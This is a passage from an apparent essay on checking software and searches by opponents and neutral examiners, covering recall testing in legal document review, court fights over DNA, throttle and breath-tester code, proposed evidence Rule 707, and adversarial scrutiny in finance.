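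The order applies the same test to a company that reads every document by hand, using 500 documents from the accepted pile and 2,500 from the rejected pile. This addresses the complaint that courts hold software to a stricter standard than people.

In July 2026 the parties to an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several large insurers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to adopt a smaller version. Their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) sets out samples of 400, 400 and 1,200, and the same formula:

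**Recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read)**

Each quantity is an estimate of the number of responsive documents in one pile. To get it, the company multiplies the size of the pile by the share of its sample that the blind labeller called responsive. For example, with a million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
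| Identified as responsive | 100,000 | 400 | 360 | 90,000 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 200,000 | 400 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Ruled out by the software, unread | 700,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 14,000 |

The company found 90,000 of an estimated 108,000 responsive documents, so its recall is about 83%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unread pile, where each responsive document in the sample represents nearly 600 others. If the sample had contained 34 responsive documents instead of 24, recall would be 79%, and with 14 it would be 88%. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. Allowing for error in all three samples, true recall is probably between about 78% and 88%. The larger *Broiler Chicken* samples would narrow this range to about four percentage points either way.

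The Zelis parties set a minimum of 70%. If the estimate falls short, the company must normally search further and repeat the test. Otherwise, the search is presumed adequate, but the parties must also consider what kind of documents the company missed. In the example, the best evidence would be the 32 responsive documents from the two rejected piles, which might all be routine invoices or might include ten from the same manager.

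The opponent sees those documents under both protocols, unless they are privileged. *Broiler Chicken* also gives her a table listing the pile and new label for each of the 3,000 documents. The Zelis protocol gives her the totals for each pile but lets the company withhold which pile each document came from, so she may not be able to tell whether a person or the software made a given mistake.

A random sample of the unread pile can reveal that a search failed even if nobody knows why. Slanted training examples, misread scans and stopping early all leave responsive documents in that pile, and the person labelling the sample has a fair chance of finding some of them. She is much less likely to catch a small but decisive omission. If 21 crucial emails were in an unread pile of 700,000, the chance that a sample of 1,200 documents would include even one is about 3.5%. Losing all 21 would also barely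 change recall. For omissions like Qualcomm's, an opponent who knows what to ask about is more useful than a random sample or a recall figure.

### What the recall figure can leave out

The *Broiler Chicken* and Zelis formulas count only documents that passed the earlier filters. In the example, if keywords had already removed a fifth of the responsive documents, true recall would be about 67%, not 83%.

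Francis's *Report and Recommendation* (2021) treats a gap like this as a serious defect. Francis, a retired judge, was the special master in a price-fixing case about chemicals used to make polyurethane foam. The defendants had collected more than 10 million documents and wanted to measure the recall of their classifier alone. Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, gave the same warning about layering as the patients' lawyers in the Valsartan case. If each of the two stages had 70% recall, the defendants would report 70% after finding only 49% of the relevant documents. Francis called it plainly unreasonable to calculate recall for the classifier alone.

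He also held that a company has to validate its keywords as well as its software. The LinkedIn order is harder on requesting parties. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), it lets a company filter by keyword first, at least when the opposing party hasn't shown that the search terms are deficient.

The *Broiler Chicken* order offers a partial remedy by letting the requesting party name a limited number of employees and ask the company to run its classifier on all their email, with no keyword filter. The Zelis parties agreed to discuss new search terms if the documents they receive suggest that the old terms are missing relevant documents.

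As described earlier, a ceiling on elusion ignores how common responsive documents are. In a discard pile of a million documents, the 3% ceiling in the Cerebras protocol would allow 30,000 missed responsive documents, so a company that found 60,000 could pass with 67% recall. Guaranteeing 80% recall would require a ceiling of 1.5%, or 0.5% if the company had found only 20,000. A court that wants to set a minimum should therefore set it for recall.

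Elusion is still useful for estimating recall. In Francis's example, a company estimates that 3% of its 100,000 documents are responsive and stops after reading 70,000, when it has found 2,100 of the expected 3,000. In a sample of the other 30,000, 5% are responsive, which means the company missed about 1,500. Its recall is 58%, not the 70% it was aiming for, because its first estimate was too low.

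### Who does the labelling

Blind testing doesn't solve the problem of biased labels, because the labeller usually still works for the producing party. Both protocols even allow the company to use a lawyer who took part in the original review.

A labeller who reads the request more narrowly will make the search look better. In the worked example, suppose half the responsive documents in the two rejected piles are complaints about promotion that don't mention race or sex, and the labeller thinks such complaints fall outside the request. She would count 4 and 12 responsive documents instead of 8 and 24. The estimate of missed documents would fall from 18,000 to 9,000, and estimated recall would rise from 83% to 91%.

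The opponent can't catch this from the documents she receives, because they are the ones the labeller called responsive. She would need to read some that the labeller rejected. If the labeller had wrongly rejected another 24 documents from the unread pile's sample, the true recall would be about 74%. If she read a random 300 of the sampled documents that the labeller had called irrelevant, she would expect to find about six of those 24. Judges ordered both New York City and Uber to hand over 300 documents.

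In April 2026 one defendant in the hair relaxer litigation, RNA Corporation, agreed to a protocol for reviewing documents with a language model. According to ComplexDiscovery, the parties agreed to a blind review of at least 2,500 documents from different piles, with 80% recall as the presumptive benchmark. RNA must also describe the categories of documents it treats as non-responsive, hand over the relevant documents from its seed set, and keep its final prompts in case problems appear later.

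Providing the descriptions takes little effort and helps guard against a labeller who labels too narrowly. An opponent who read that the company was excluding "general complaints about promotion" could object before anyone drew a sample. But she would be relying on the company to describe its categories candidly, and she would learn very little from a description that was too broad.

Grossman, who helped negotiate this protocol, was also the special master in *Broiler Chicken*, so much of current blind-testing practice reflects one expert's views. Approval from several courts is therefore weaker evidence for the method than several independent evaluations would be, though that doesn't make the method wrong.

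Opinions also differ on whether the test should count human reviewers' mistakes. Francis thought the foam plaintiffs were asking for too much when they insisted that it should. He reasoned that it is too late to retrain a careless reviewer by the time recall is calculated, and that a court could allow for such mistakes by raising the target from 70% to perhaps 72% or 75%. In the worked example, ignoring reviewers' mistakes would raise recall from 83% to 88%, so Francis's adjustment is about right there. It would be too small if the reviewers had read the request much too narrowly.

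### Language models, older classifiers and people

Disagreement between labellers can also determine which kind of software looks best. In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity aiR, which uses a language model, found 88% of the responsive documents in a test, while a review with an older Relativity classifier found 64%. LinkedIn had used the same aiR tool, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that LinkedIn's opponents never challenged the use of the tool itself.

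Redgrave shared its data, and Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, showed that the comparison was unfair. In the older process, junior lawyers read what the classifier selected and could throw documents out. The language model's choices went through without that check. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools:

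| Who makes the final decision | Language-model tool | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The headline figures came from opposite corners of this table. The 97.2% isn't a realistic alternative because the older classifier had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents by that point. Only about 7% of the collection was responsive, so more than 90% of what the company handed over would have been irrelevant. A more economical version of the older method, trained on 2,000 labels from the junior lawyers, did about as well as the language model.

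All these figures treat one expert's labels as correct. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers called responsive. Dividing the number of documents that both called responsive by the number that at least one did gives an overlap of 0.32. Other studies of professional reviewers found overlaps between 0.16 and 0.35, and even one expert labelling the same documents at different times had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81.

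The language model did better than people on this measure, with an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, when the researchers counted only the documents it rated responsive or highly responsive. The overlap fell to 0.28 when they also counted marginal documents, which they had to do to reach 88% recall. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the tool is comparable, but not superior, to manual review and the older classifiers.

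That conclusion rests on one lawsuit, one set of prompts and 73 responsive documents in a sample of 1,000. The documents came from the opioid litigation, which was covered so widely in the press that the language model's training data may have included a good deal about it. Redgrave kept its prompts confidential, and Relativity would not disclose enough about its prices for anyone to compare costs. The critics have an interest too, since Grossman and Cormack trademarked the name Continuous Active Learning. Still, they found a real flaw in the headline comparison, which they could do only because Redgrave gave them the data.

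These disagreements mean that a low score on a blind test doesn't prove anyone cheated. If the junior lawyers had made every final decision and this expert had done the blind labelling, recall could not have exceeded about 66%. An opposing auditor should therefore look for a pattern in the missed documents before accusing the company of hiding them.

### When the requesting party games the test

A requesting party has fewer chances to cheat because she doesn't run the software. Guha and colleagues expect errors to favour the producing party for the same reason. But the requesting party can still propose training examples that make the classifier mark too much as responsive, or send many overlapping requests and refuse to let one model handle them. She can also exaggerate how opaque the software is to justify closer supervision, when her real aim is to raise costs or see confidential documents.

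The foam plaintiffs wanted the search to continue until two successive batches contained no more than 5 to 10% responsive documents, and none of those documents were new or more than marginally relevant. Francis thought it was sensible to look at the contents of the last batches, but that a fixed rule would be arbitrary because a batch might be full of technically responsive invoices that nobody needs. He also objected to the demand for "substantially all" responsive documents, because the law requires only a reasonable search.

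Proportionality is the main limit on such demands. Under the federal rules, a judge weighs the burden of a request against its likely benefit, considering what is at stake and what each side can afford. Cheaper AI review might justify larger searches. One industry executive read the LinkedIn order as a sign that it won't, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the judge ruled only on the volumes and evidence in that case.

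A company that complains about the burden needs figures to support its complaint. The foam defendants assumed they would have to read about 75% of any additional documents to reach 70% recall, but admitted the proportion varies from case to case. Grossman cited studies in which reviewers read only one or two irrelevant documents for each responsive one. The defendants never said what storing the extra documents would cost, and Francis found their estimates too unreliable to justify rejecting all the plaintiffs' search terms.

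Fixed caps can prevent some of these arguments. In *Broiler Chicken*, the plaintiffs and the defendants could each propose one more round of search terms, and had to explain why. Either side could suggest examples for training the classifier, but the producing party could refuse them, and any dispute went to the special master. Sample sizes were also fixed, though a party could ask for smaller ones if the standard size was out of proportion to the case.

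Confidentiality needs separate protection, because even irrelevant documents can embarrass a company, reveal wrongdoing or help its opponent in another lawsuit. Courts can let only the opponent's outside lawyers and experts read sensitive documents, and the parties can agree that the opponent must return irrelevant ones. Restricting access keeps a competitor's managers from learning trade secrets, but it is less effective if the same lawyers might bring the next lawsuit, since they can't forget what they have read.

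Guha and colleagues suggest that an independent expert, perhaps a special master, could instead examine the software and documents under a duty of secrecy and advise the judge. Such an expert can also check the opponent's accusations. In the foam case, the plaintiffs offered examples of documents they said the defendants' search terms would have missed. The defendants showed that their terms would have caught all but one, which did not appear to be responsive. Francis recommended that the court reject both sides' proposals.

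## Software examined by both a neutral body and an opposing expert

In document-review disputes, a neutral expert and an opponent rarely both examine the same classifier. American courts have come closer to this in cases involving a car's throttle software, programs that interpret DNA, and machines that test drivers' breath. Programmers wrote the rules in these systems by hand, so an expert could look for mistakes in the source code. The two examinations are only roughly comparable, because the opponent often looked later or for longer, or asked a different question.

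### Toyota's throttle

In 2010, after reports of Toyota cars speeding up by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. In 2011, the engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous incidents. They also warned that this did not clear the system, because no realistic amount of testing could rule out such a fault.

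Jean Bookout crashed a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in 2007, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), the plaintiffs' software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in programs built into machines.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten months | Well over a year |
| Access | Source code, cars, and Toyota's account of the design | Source code in a guarded room, test results from cars, and NASA's published report |
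| Finding | No proof that electronics caused the incidents | A memory fault could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open |
| Left open | Whether a fault too rare to appear in tests could do so | Whether this happened in Bookout's car |

Barr testified that Toyota had given NASA wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could correct its own errors, but in the 2005 Camry it couldn't. Toyota had also put the peak use of the stack, one area of memory, at 41%, but Barr calculated at least 94%. A stack that overflows can overwrite the data that keeps the program's tasks running. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

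A memory fault of this kind leaves no trace, so nobody could show that one had occurred in Bookout's car. Toyota blamed the driver. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. Most of Barr's roughly 800-page report is still confidential, so other engineers can't check it properly. Toyota's $1.2 billion agreement with federal prosecutors in 2014 doesn't settle the question either, because it concerned the company's statements about floor mats and sticking pedals.

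The two reviews contradict each other less than the verdict suggests. NASA looked for evidence that the electronics had caused real incidents, while Barr looked for a way they could. He also had more time and could start from NASA's work. He was more willing to doubt Toyota's account, which is the advantage most closely tied to working for an opponent, but a neutral team given another year and told to verify everything Toyota said might have found the same faults.

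### A DNA program that changed after its approval

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA mixtures from several people, such as the traces on a gun. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. A state commission on forensic science approved the program in 2010. It was used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017, according to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022).

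For about five years, judges refused defence lawyers' requests to see the source code. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered its disclosure in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. DNA programs compare samples at a set of locations, each of which has several common variants. If the variants found in a mixture at one location together made up at least 97% of those in the population, the function dropped that location from the calculation, even if including it would have helped the defendant.

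Adams and other researchers later reported in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019) that 104 of 439 validation samples from the laboratory, about 24%, triggered the function. For people whose DNA was not in the mixture, it pushed the results towards wrongly including them. This shows that the function affected the program's output, but it does not establish how many defendants would have had a different verdict.

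The laboratory had changed the program after the commission approved it, which partly explains why the commission missed the function. A neutral inspector could also have found it by comparing the approved version with the one in use, but nobody made that comparison until a defendant had a reason to ask for it. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that the trial judge should have examined whether scientists generally accepted FST before admitting its results. The court wanted an objective review by people with no professional interest in the program, which is closer to a better neutral evaluator than to an opposing expert.

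### Breath testers

*State v. Chun* (2008) concerned the Alcotest, a breath tester that New Jersey police used on suspected drunk drivers. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge as special master. The maker, Draeger, eventually agreed to let two outside firms read the source code, one chosen by the defendants and the other by Draeger.

The defendants' firm said the code fell well short of industry standards and contained thousands of potential errors. Most of these were departures from good programming practice, and the court did not accept that they made the readings unreliable. But because of one error, the program could report the wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction for those cases and required changes to the software, but otherwise found the machine reliable enough to use.

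The source code review could not detect careless use of the machine. Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court threw out more than 20,000 Alcotest results because a police sergeant had skipped a step when calibrating the machines. Auditors reviewing training choices could similarly approve a classifier's code and miss that somebody loaded the wrong set of emails.

Opposing reviewers found even less of consequence in Minnesota. Drivers there fought for years to see the source code of another breath tester, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN. Their experts eventually examined it and found flaws, but the trial judge who heard thousands of consolidated challenges concluded that the flaws did not make the alcohol readings unreliable. He made an exception for some cases in which the machine reported that a driver had not blown hard enough. The state's Supreme Court upheld his decision in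 2012, in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings*. The review was still useful to the courts because it showed that the readings were mostly sound.

### Getting access to TrueAllele

TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics, also interprets mixed DNA. Butler and colleagues at the US standards institute listed eight studies that tested it. Abebe and colleagues point out that the company's chief executive co-authored seven of them, and that the eighth thanked him and two employees. The program had therefore not received a fully independent test through peer review.

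In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give a murder defendant's experts the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele, under an order protecting the company's secrets. The company had estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The judges did not find that TrueAllele was wrong, but they decided that the experts should be free to try reading the code, partly because of what source code reviews had uncovered in other DNA programs.

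Even when a court allows a review, the terms of access can make it useless. Abebe and colleagues describe a TrueAllele case in which the company first offered to show the code on a read-only iPad and let the defence take notes with pen and paper. The defence team got better terms only after skilled lawyers from around the country joined the effort, and few defendants could arrange that.

### From written rules to trained models

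Source code reveals much less about a trained model than about a conventional program. The function that Adams found was an explicit instruction to discard data, which someone who knew the programming language could read. In a document classifier that ignores complaints about promotion, the rule may instead be spread across numbers the model learned from the labels, so an expert could read every line of the training program and find nothing wrong.

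But people still write the code around a model. That code removes duplicates, filters documents and chooses which files enter the training set. A hidden step in it that discarded data could have the same effect as FST's function. Version control matters even more, since retraining can change a model's behaviour without anyone editing the code. A court that lets an opponent audit one version should require the company to disclose later changes.

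Trained models are easier to audit in one respect. A classifier that has learned a slanted rule will apply it to many documents, so an auditor can detect the pattern from a modest sample. By contrast, Barr was looking for a failure that might occur once in a huge number of journeys, which test drives could easily miss.

### Letting the defence choose the test

Abebe and colleagues don't think reading source code is enough even for conventional software, because code alone doesn't give an error rate. FST supports their point, since Adams found the function by reading the code, but measuring its effect required running the program on samples.

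They propose robust adversarial testing, in which the defence decides which inputs to test and what counts as acceptable performance. It has three steps:

1. **Collect the data.** The defence gathers samples with known answers, mostly from existing validation studies.
2. **Choose the groups.** It picks features of the defendant's case, such as the number of people in a DNA mixture, and selects the samples that share them.
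3. **Set the check.** It chooses a measure, such as how often the program wrongly links someone to a sample, and a threshold for passing.

In their notation, *A* is the program, *F* is the family of groups, and *Q* is a group in *F*. The program passes only if check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*, so it has to do well enough on its worst group.

As with recall, a good average can hide a bad result for one group. If a program makes 20 errors on 1,000 mixtures, but 12 of them are among the 50 mixtures most like the defendant's, its error rate is 2% overall and 24% for that group. A neutral study could report only the 2% figure in good faith, because its designers had no reason to examine those 50 separately.

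Abebe and colleagues prefer to have an opponent stress-test the software, mainly because independent scientists have to choose their test cases before they know who will be on trial. They consider neutral oversight bodies essential, but not well placed to run this kind of test. They would put technical staff in public defenders' offices, as the Legal Aid Society in New York City has done, because those offices already have a duty to fight for the accused.

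This method can reject sound programs by chance. More than 20 factors affect how well DNA programs perform. If the defence tested every pair of 20 factors, it would run 190 checks, and a sound program with a 5% chance of failing each one would fail nine or ten on average. Requiring programs to pass every check would therefore reject nearly all of them. The adaptive audits described earlier deal with this by counting the auditor's failed attempts as well as her successes.

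There may also be too little test data. Showing with 95% confidence that a program's error rate is below 5% would take 59 correct answers in a row. One public collection has several hundred DNA mixtures from two to four people, and matching on two or three features could leave only a handful. Under the proposed rules, a group that is too small counts as a failure. This puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the software, but an opponent could defeat any program by defining the groups narrowly enough.

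Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that a defence could choose cases on which the program is certain to fail. The rules of evidence provide some protection, because a judge can exclude irrelevant tests, but the framework doesn't settle what happens when the prosecution disputes the choices. A neutral expert might be most useful here, deciding which groups are relevant before either side sees the results.

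The framework should also work well for trained systems, because it treats the program as something that turns inputs into outputs. The former employee's auditor took much the same approach when she tested the promotions committee's emails.

### Proposed rule 707

The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence has been considering a related gap in Rule 702, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule may not apply if a party offers a program's output without an expert. For example, a police officer who can run facial recognition software but doesn't know how it works might present a match.

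The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) set out a proposed Rule 707. The rule would hold "machine-generated evidence" to the standards for expert testimony if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It would not cover "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers.

According to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), 27 public commenters opposed the rule, 27 supported it with changes, and three supported it as written. Many thought "machine-generated" could cover almost anything, including emails. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors often offer such evidence, saw no demonstrated need for the rule, but public defenders, who often have to respond to it, said the problem was already occurring in court.

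Several commenters wanted the rule to help opponents examine the software. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked for discovery provisions. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, wanted judges to consider whether independent evaluators had tested the system and whether its owner had told the parties enough about how it works. The committee's revised draft, in Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, puts versions of both suggestions in its explanatory note. A judge would consider:

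- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system;
- whether the opponent and independent evaluators can use it, for instance through research licences that are available in practice;
- whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

The draft thus treats neutral evaluation and an opponent's access as separate considerations, neither of which replaces the other. But both appear only in the note, as things to weigh. The rule itself requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence.

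The draft leaves open whether an opponent may see source code that a company calls a trade secret. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has repeatedly left that question to the committees on civil and criminal procedure, neither of which appeared to be working on changes for AI. The evidence committee's agenda book quotes Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who think a party that relies on AI evidence should not be able to block its opponent from examining it, and that judges should usually order disclosure while protecting trade secrets.

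The committee, whose members include Caproni, the judge from the FST case, met on May 7, 2026. It agreed that the revised rule differed enough from the original to need another round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. Furman explains that the members first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and help them decide whether the country needs such a rule. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, also took no action and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

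The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants' interests, asks the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

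Even then, the rule would apply to few of the disputes described here. It applies only when no expert testifies, and the parties relying on FST and TrueAllele usually had one testify. State courts would not have to follow it. It also covers only evidence at trial, so it would not help the former employee find out how a company's classifier selected the emails she received.

### The reviews that nobody hears about

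These cases are a poor guide to how often opponents find serious faults. Suppose opposing experts examine 100 programs and find something serious in ten. If journalists and law professors write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the reviews they cover will have found a serious fault, although the true rate is 10%. Opponents also tend to ask to examine software they already suspect, and hired experts may lean towards the side that pays them when judging how serious a flaw is.

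Confidentiality hides both clean results and faults. A defence expert who finds nothing may not testify, and the defendant may plead guilty. A company that learns of an embarrassing fault can settle, as Toyota did with many other drivers after *Bookout*. Refusing access also hides faults. If Caproni had refused it, as earlier judges did, FST would probably still look like a program that a state commission had approved and nobody had shown to be wrong.

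The breath-tester cases are a better guide to the usual result, because the courts published their conclusions even though the machines mostly passed. A court could get better evidence by having the parties register each review before it starts and report the outcome whatever it is, with secret details removed. It could also give a neutral expert the same time and access as the opponent and compare their findings, which none of these cases did.

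## Adversarial checking in finance

A short seller bets that a company's share price will fall, and profits from finding a fault in the company's software only if other investors hear about it and believe it, whereas a litigant who finds the same fault can settle and keep it quiet. Other examiners in finance include buyers, who inspect companies before taking them over, regulators, who test banks with models that the banks want disclosed, and critics whom banks employ to challenge their own models. These examiners differ in what they stand to gain and how much they can see, and each arrangement encourages a different kind of cheating.

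### Who exposes corporate fraud

To sell short, an investor borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one to return to the lender. If she sells at $100 and buys at $60, she keeps $40, less the cost of borrowing. She can profit by finding a company's hidden faults, but she has no right to see its records.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied who exposed reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies, dismissed cases and cheap settlements, which left 216. Almost all of these ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so the frauds are technically alleged. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the events that exposed the fraud. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*,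 not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

In 64 cases the company's own management revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues divided the other 152 as follows.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | A reward if the company had cheated the government, but often their job |
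| Short sellers | 14.5% | Trading profits |
| Stock analysts | About 14% | Reputation |
| Journalists | 13% | Reputation and better jobs |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% | Career prospects |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Reputation, but often the client |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | Career prospects |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees and new business |
| Shareholders | 3% | The value of their shares |

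The figure for short sellers is a generous estimate. They rarely admit to being the source, so Dyck and colleagues credited them with exposing a fraud whenever short selling in the three months before the news was far above its level in the previous year. Some of those traders may only have heard the same rumours as the person who exposed the fraud.

Auditors had better access than almost anyone, yet they exposed only about one fraud in ten. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and did not expose it. The companies they audited chose and paid them, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Much else happened in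 those years, including the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, but the increase suggests that neutral examiners find more when they are clearly required to look.

Employees have good access to information about fraud but usually little reason to reveal it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Healthcare is different because the government pays many of the bills, and US law gives a person who reveals fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. A court that wanted to know how a company had trained a classifier might similarly learn more by rewarding someone who labelled the documents than by admitting an outside expert.

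The researchers estimated that a financial reward made a group 23 percentage points more likely to be the one that exposed a fraud, while a lack of inside information made it 15 points less likely. The second effect disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because people investigate harder when more is at stake. The data can't include frauds that nobody discovered, or those that never happened because an auditor was watching.

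### When a short seller misleads

A short seller can profit from a false report even if the share price falls only briefly. Suppose she sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $50, publishes a false report under an invented name, and buys the shares back the next day at $44, making $600,000. If the price returns to $50 a week later, the investors who sold in a panic have lost money, but she has already closed her position.

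In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous written attacks on mid-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks, then sharply reversed. He estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack. He thought the most likely cause was manipulative trading in stock options by the authors, who can start again under another name if they lose credibility.

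Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, disputes nearly all of this. Block (2022) argues in *Distorting the Shorts* that Mitts's own data show investors mostly regarded the reports as correct, and that the authors' trading did not cause the price falls. Block has an obvious interest here, but a reversal doesn't prove that a report was false, since investors may have overreacted to a true one. Mitts's figures are better evidence of a problem with pseudonymous attacks as a group than of lying by any particular author.

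US securities law punishes false statements of fact made with intent to deceive. In a 2018 post summarizing his research on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Mitts explained that this doesn't reach many of the attacks because they tend to consist of murky opinions, and because intent is difficult to prove when nobody knows who the author is. Many courts also doubt that ordinary trades on an open market can count as manipulation. He suggested comparing writing styles to link one pseudonym to another, and holding the websites that publish the attacks accountable.

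The SEC sued hedge fund manager Gregory Lemelson in 2018 for spreading false claims about a drug company he had bet against, and a jury later found him liable for some of them. The case was easier than most of those Mitts studied because Lemelson had published under his own name.

An opposing auditor in a lawsuit can't hide her name from the court, but she can still profit from a claim that later proves wrong, because the accusation only has to look serious until the company settles. One remedy would be to make part of the settlement depend on whether a later check confirms her findings. Takeover contracts already defer part of the payment in this way.

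### Buyers who inspect before they pay

A company's prospective buyer sees far more than a short seller does. In a process called due diligence, the buyer signs a confidentiality agreement, and its lawyers and accountants then search the company's contracts, tax returns and accounts for problems. The company can refuse to show something, but the buyer may then assume the worst, as Milgrom and Roberts's judge does when a company stays silent, and offer less.

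The buyer in an acquisition is only partly an opponent. Every fault it finds is a reason to pay less, but its managers may badly want the deal, and its bankers often earn most of their fee only if the deal goes through.

Because inspections miss things, the seller also gives warranties, which are statements of fact that the buyer can rely on. Suppose the seller of a $100 million company warrants that its largest customer hasn't said it is leaving, but the customer has said so, and the buyer loses $4 million. If the contract makes the buyer bear the first $500,000 of any loss and limits claims to $10 million, the seller owes $3.5 million. Buyers often insist that a third party hold some of the price for a year or so, in case they have a claim.

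Warranties also give the seller a reason to volunteer bad news. The contract lists exceptions to the warranties, and the buyer generally can't claim for anything listed. A seller who lists the departing customer may have to accept a lower price, but one who keeps quiet risks paying the buyer later. The seller has this incentive even if the buyer would never have thought to ask about the customer. The incentive is weaker when the buyer takes out insurance that pays in place of the seller, since the seller then loses little by being careless.

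Buyers can exploit warranties too. Some contracts let a buyer claim for a false warranty even if the buyer knew the truth before the deal closed. Such a buyer may prefer to say nothing about a fault it finds, complete the purchase and then demand compensation.

### An accountant who may rule only on the disputed items

When a company is sold, weeks or months can pass between agreeing the price and handing over the business. In that time, the seller could sell stock without replacing it and keep the cash. Contracts therefore often set a target for working capital, which is roughly the company's stock and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes in the short term. If the actual figure on the handover date is lower, the price falls by the difference.

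Say the working capital target is $10 million. A couple of months after taking over, the buyer calculates that working capital was only $7 million and asks for $3 million back. The seller concedes $500,000 for missing stock, but disputes $1.5 million for stock that the buyer calls obsolete and $1 million owed by customers who the buyer thinks won't pay. An independent accountant then rules on those two items alone. She usually has to stay within the range between the parties' figures, so the buyer will get back between $500,000 and $3 million.

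This arrangement combines opponents with a neutral evaluator. The opponents decide what is worth checking, and the evaluator decides who is right without having to re-audit the whole business. If she tends to split the difference, each side gains by starting from an extreme figure. Some contracts discourage this by making the side that loses more of the disputed amount pay more of her fee. These contracts can't do much about an error that both sides overlooked.

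A party may also try to use the accountant's narrow review to pursue a larger dispute. Chicago Bridge & Iron sold a nuclear construction business to Westinghouse in 2015 under a contract that barred post-closing claims over false warranties. Westinghouse then used the price adjustment to argue that the seller's past accounting had been wrong, and demanded more than $2 billion. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the accountant could consider changes in the business since the signing, measured by the seller's past methods, but not whether those methods had been right.

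The critical points protocol gives a court a similarly narrow job, but a third party must first show the employee's lawyers the borderline emails. A buyer doesn't need this help because it already runs the business when it draws up its list.

### Whether the tested side should see the test

The argument over bank stress tests is about how much the audited banks may see of the examiner's methods. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to estimate what the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank must have.

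In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) compare the harm from revealing a stress-test model to banks with the harm from hiding it. Banks can game the model if they know it, but if it is kept secret they may avoid useful lending for fear of failing the test.

In a simplified example, a bank fails the regulator's test if the regulator's model predicts losses of more than 10% on its loans. The model predicts 7% on a certain kind of mortgage, but the bank knows that the true figure would be 12%. If the model is public, the bank can fill its portfolio with these mortgages and pass.

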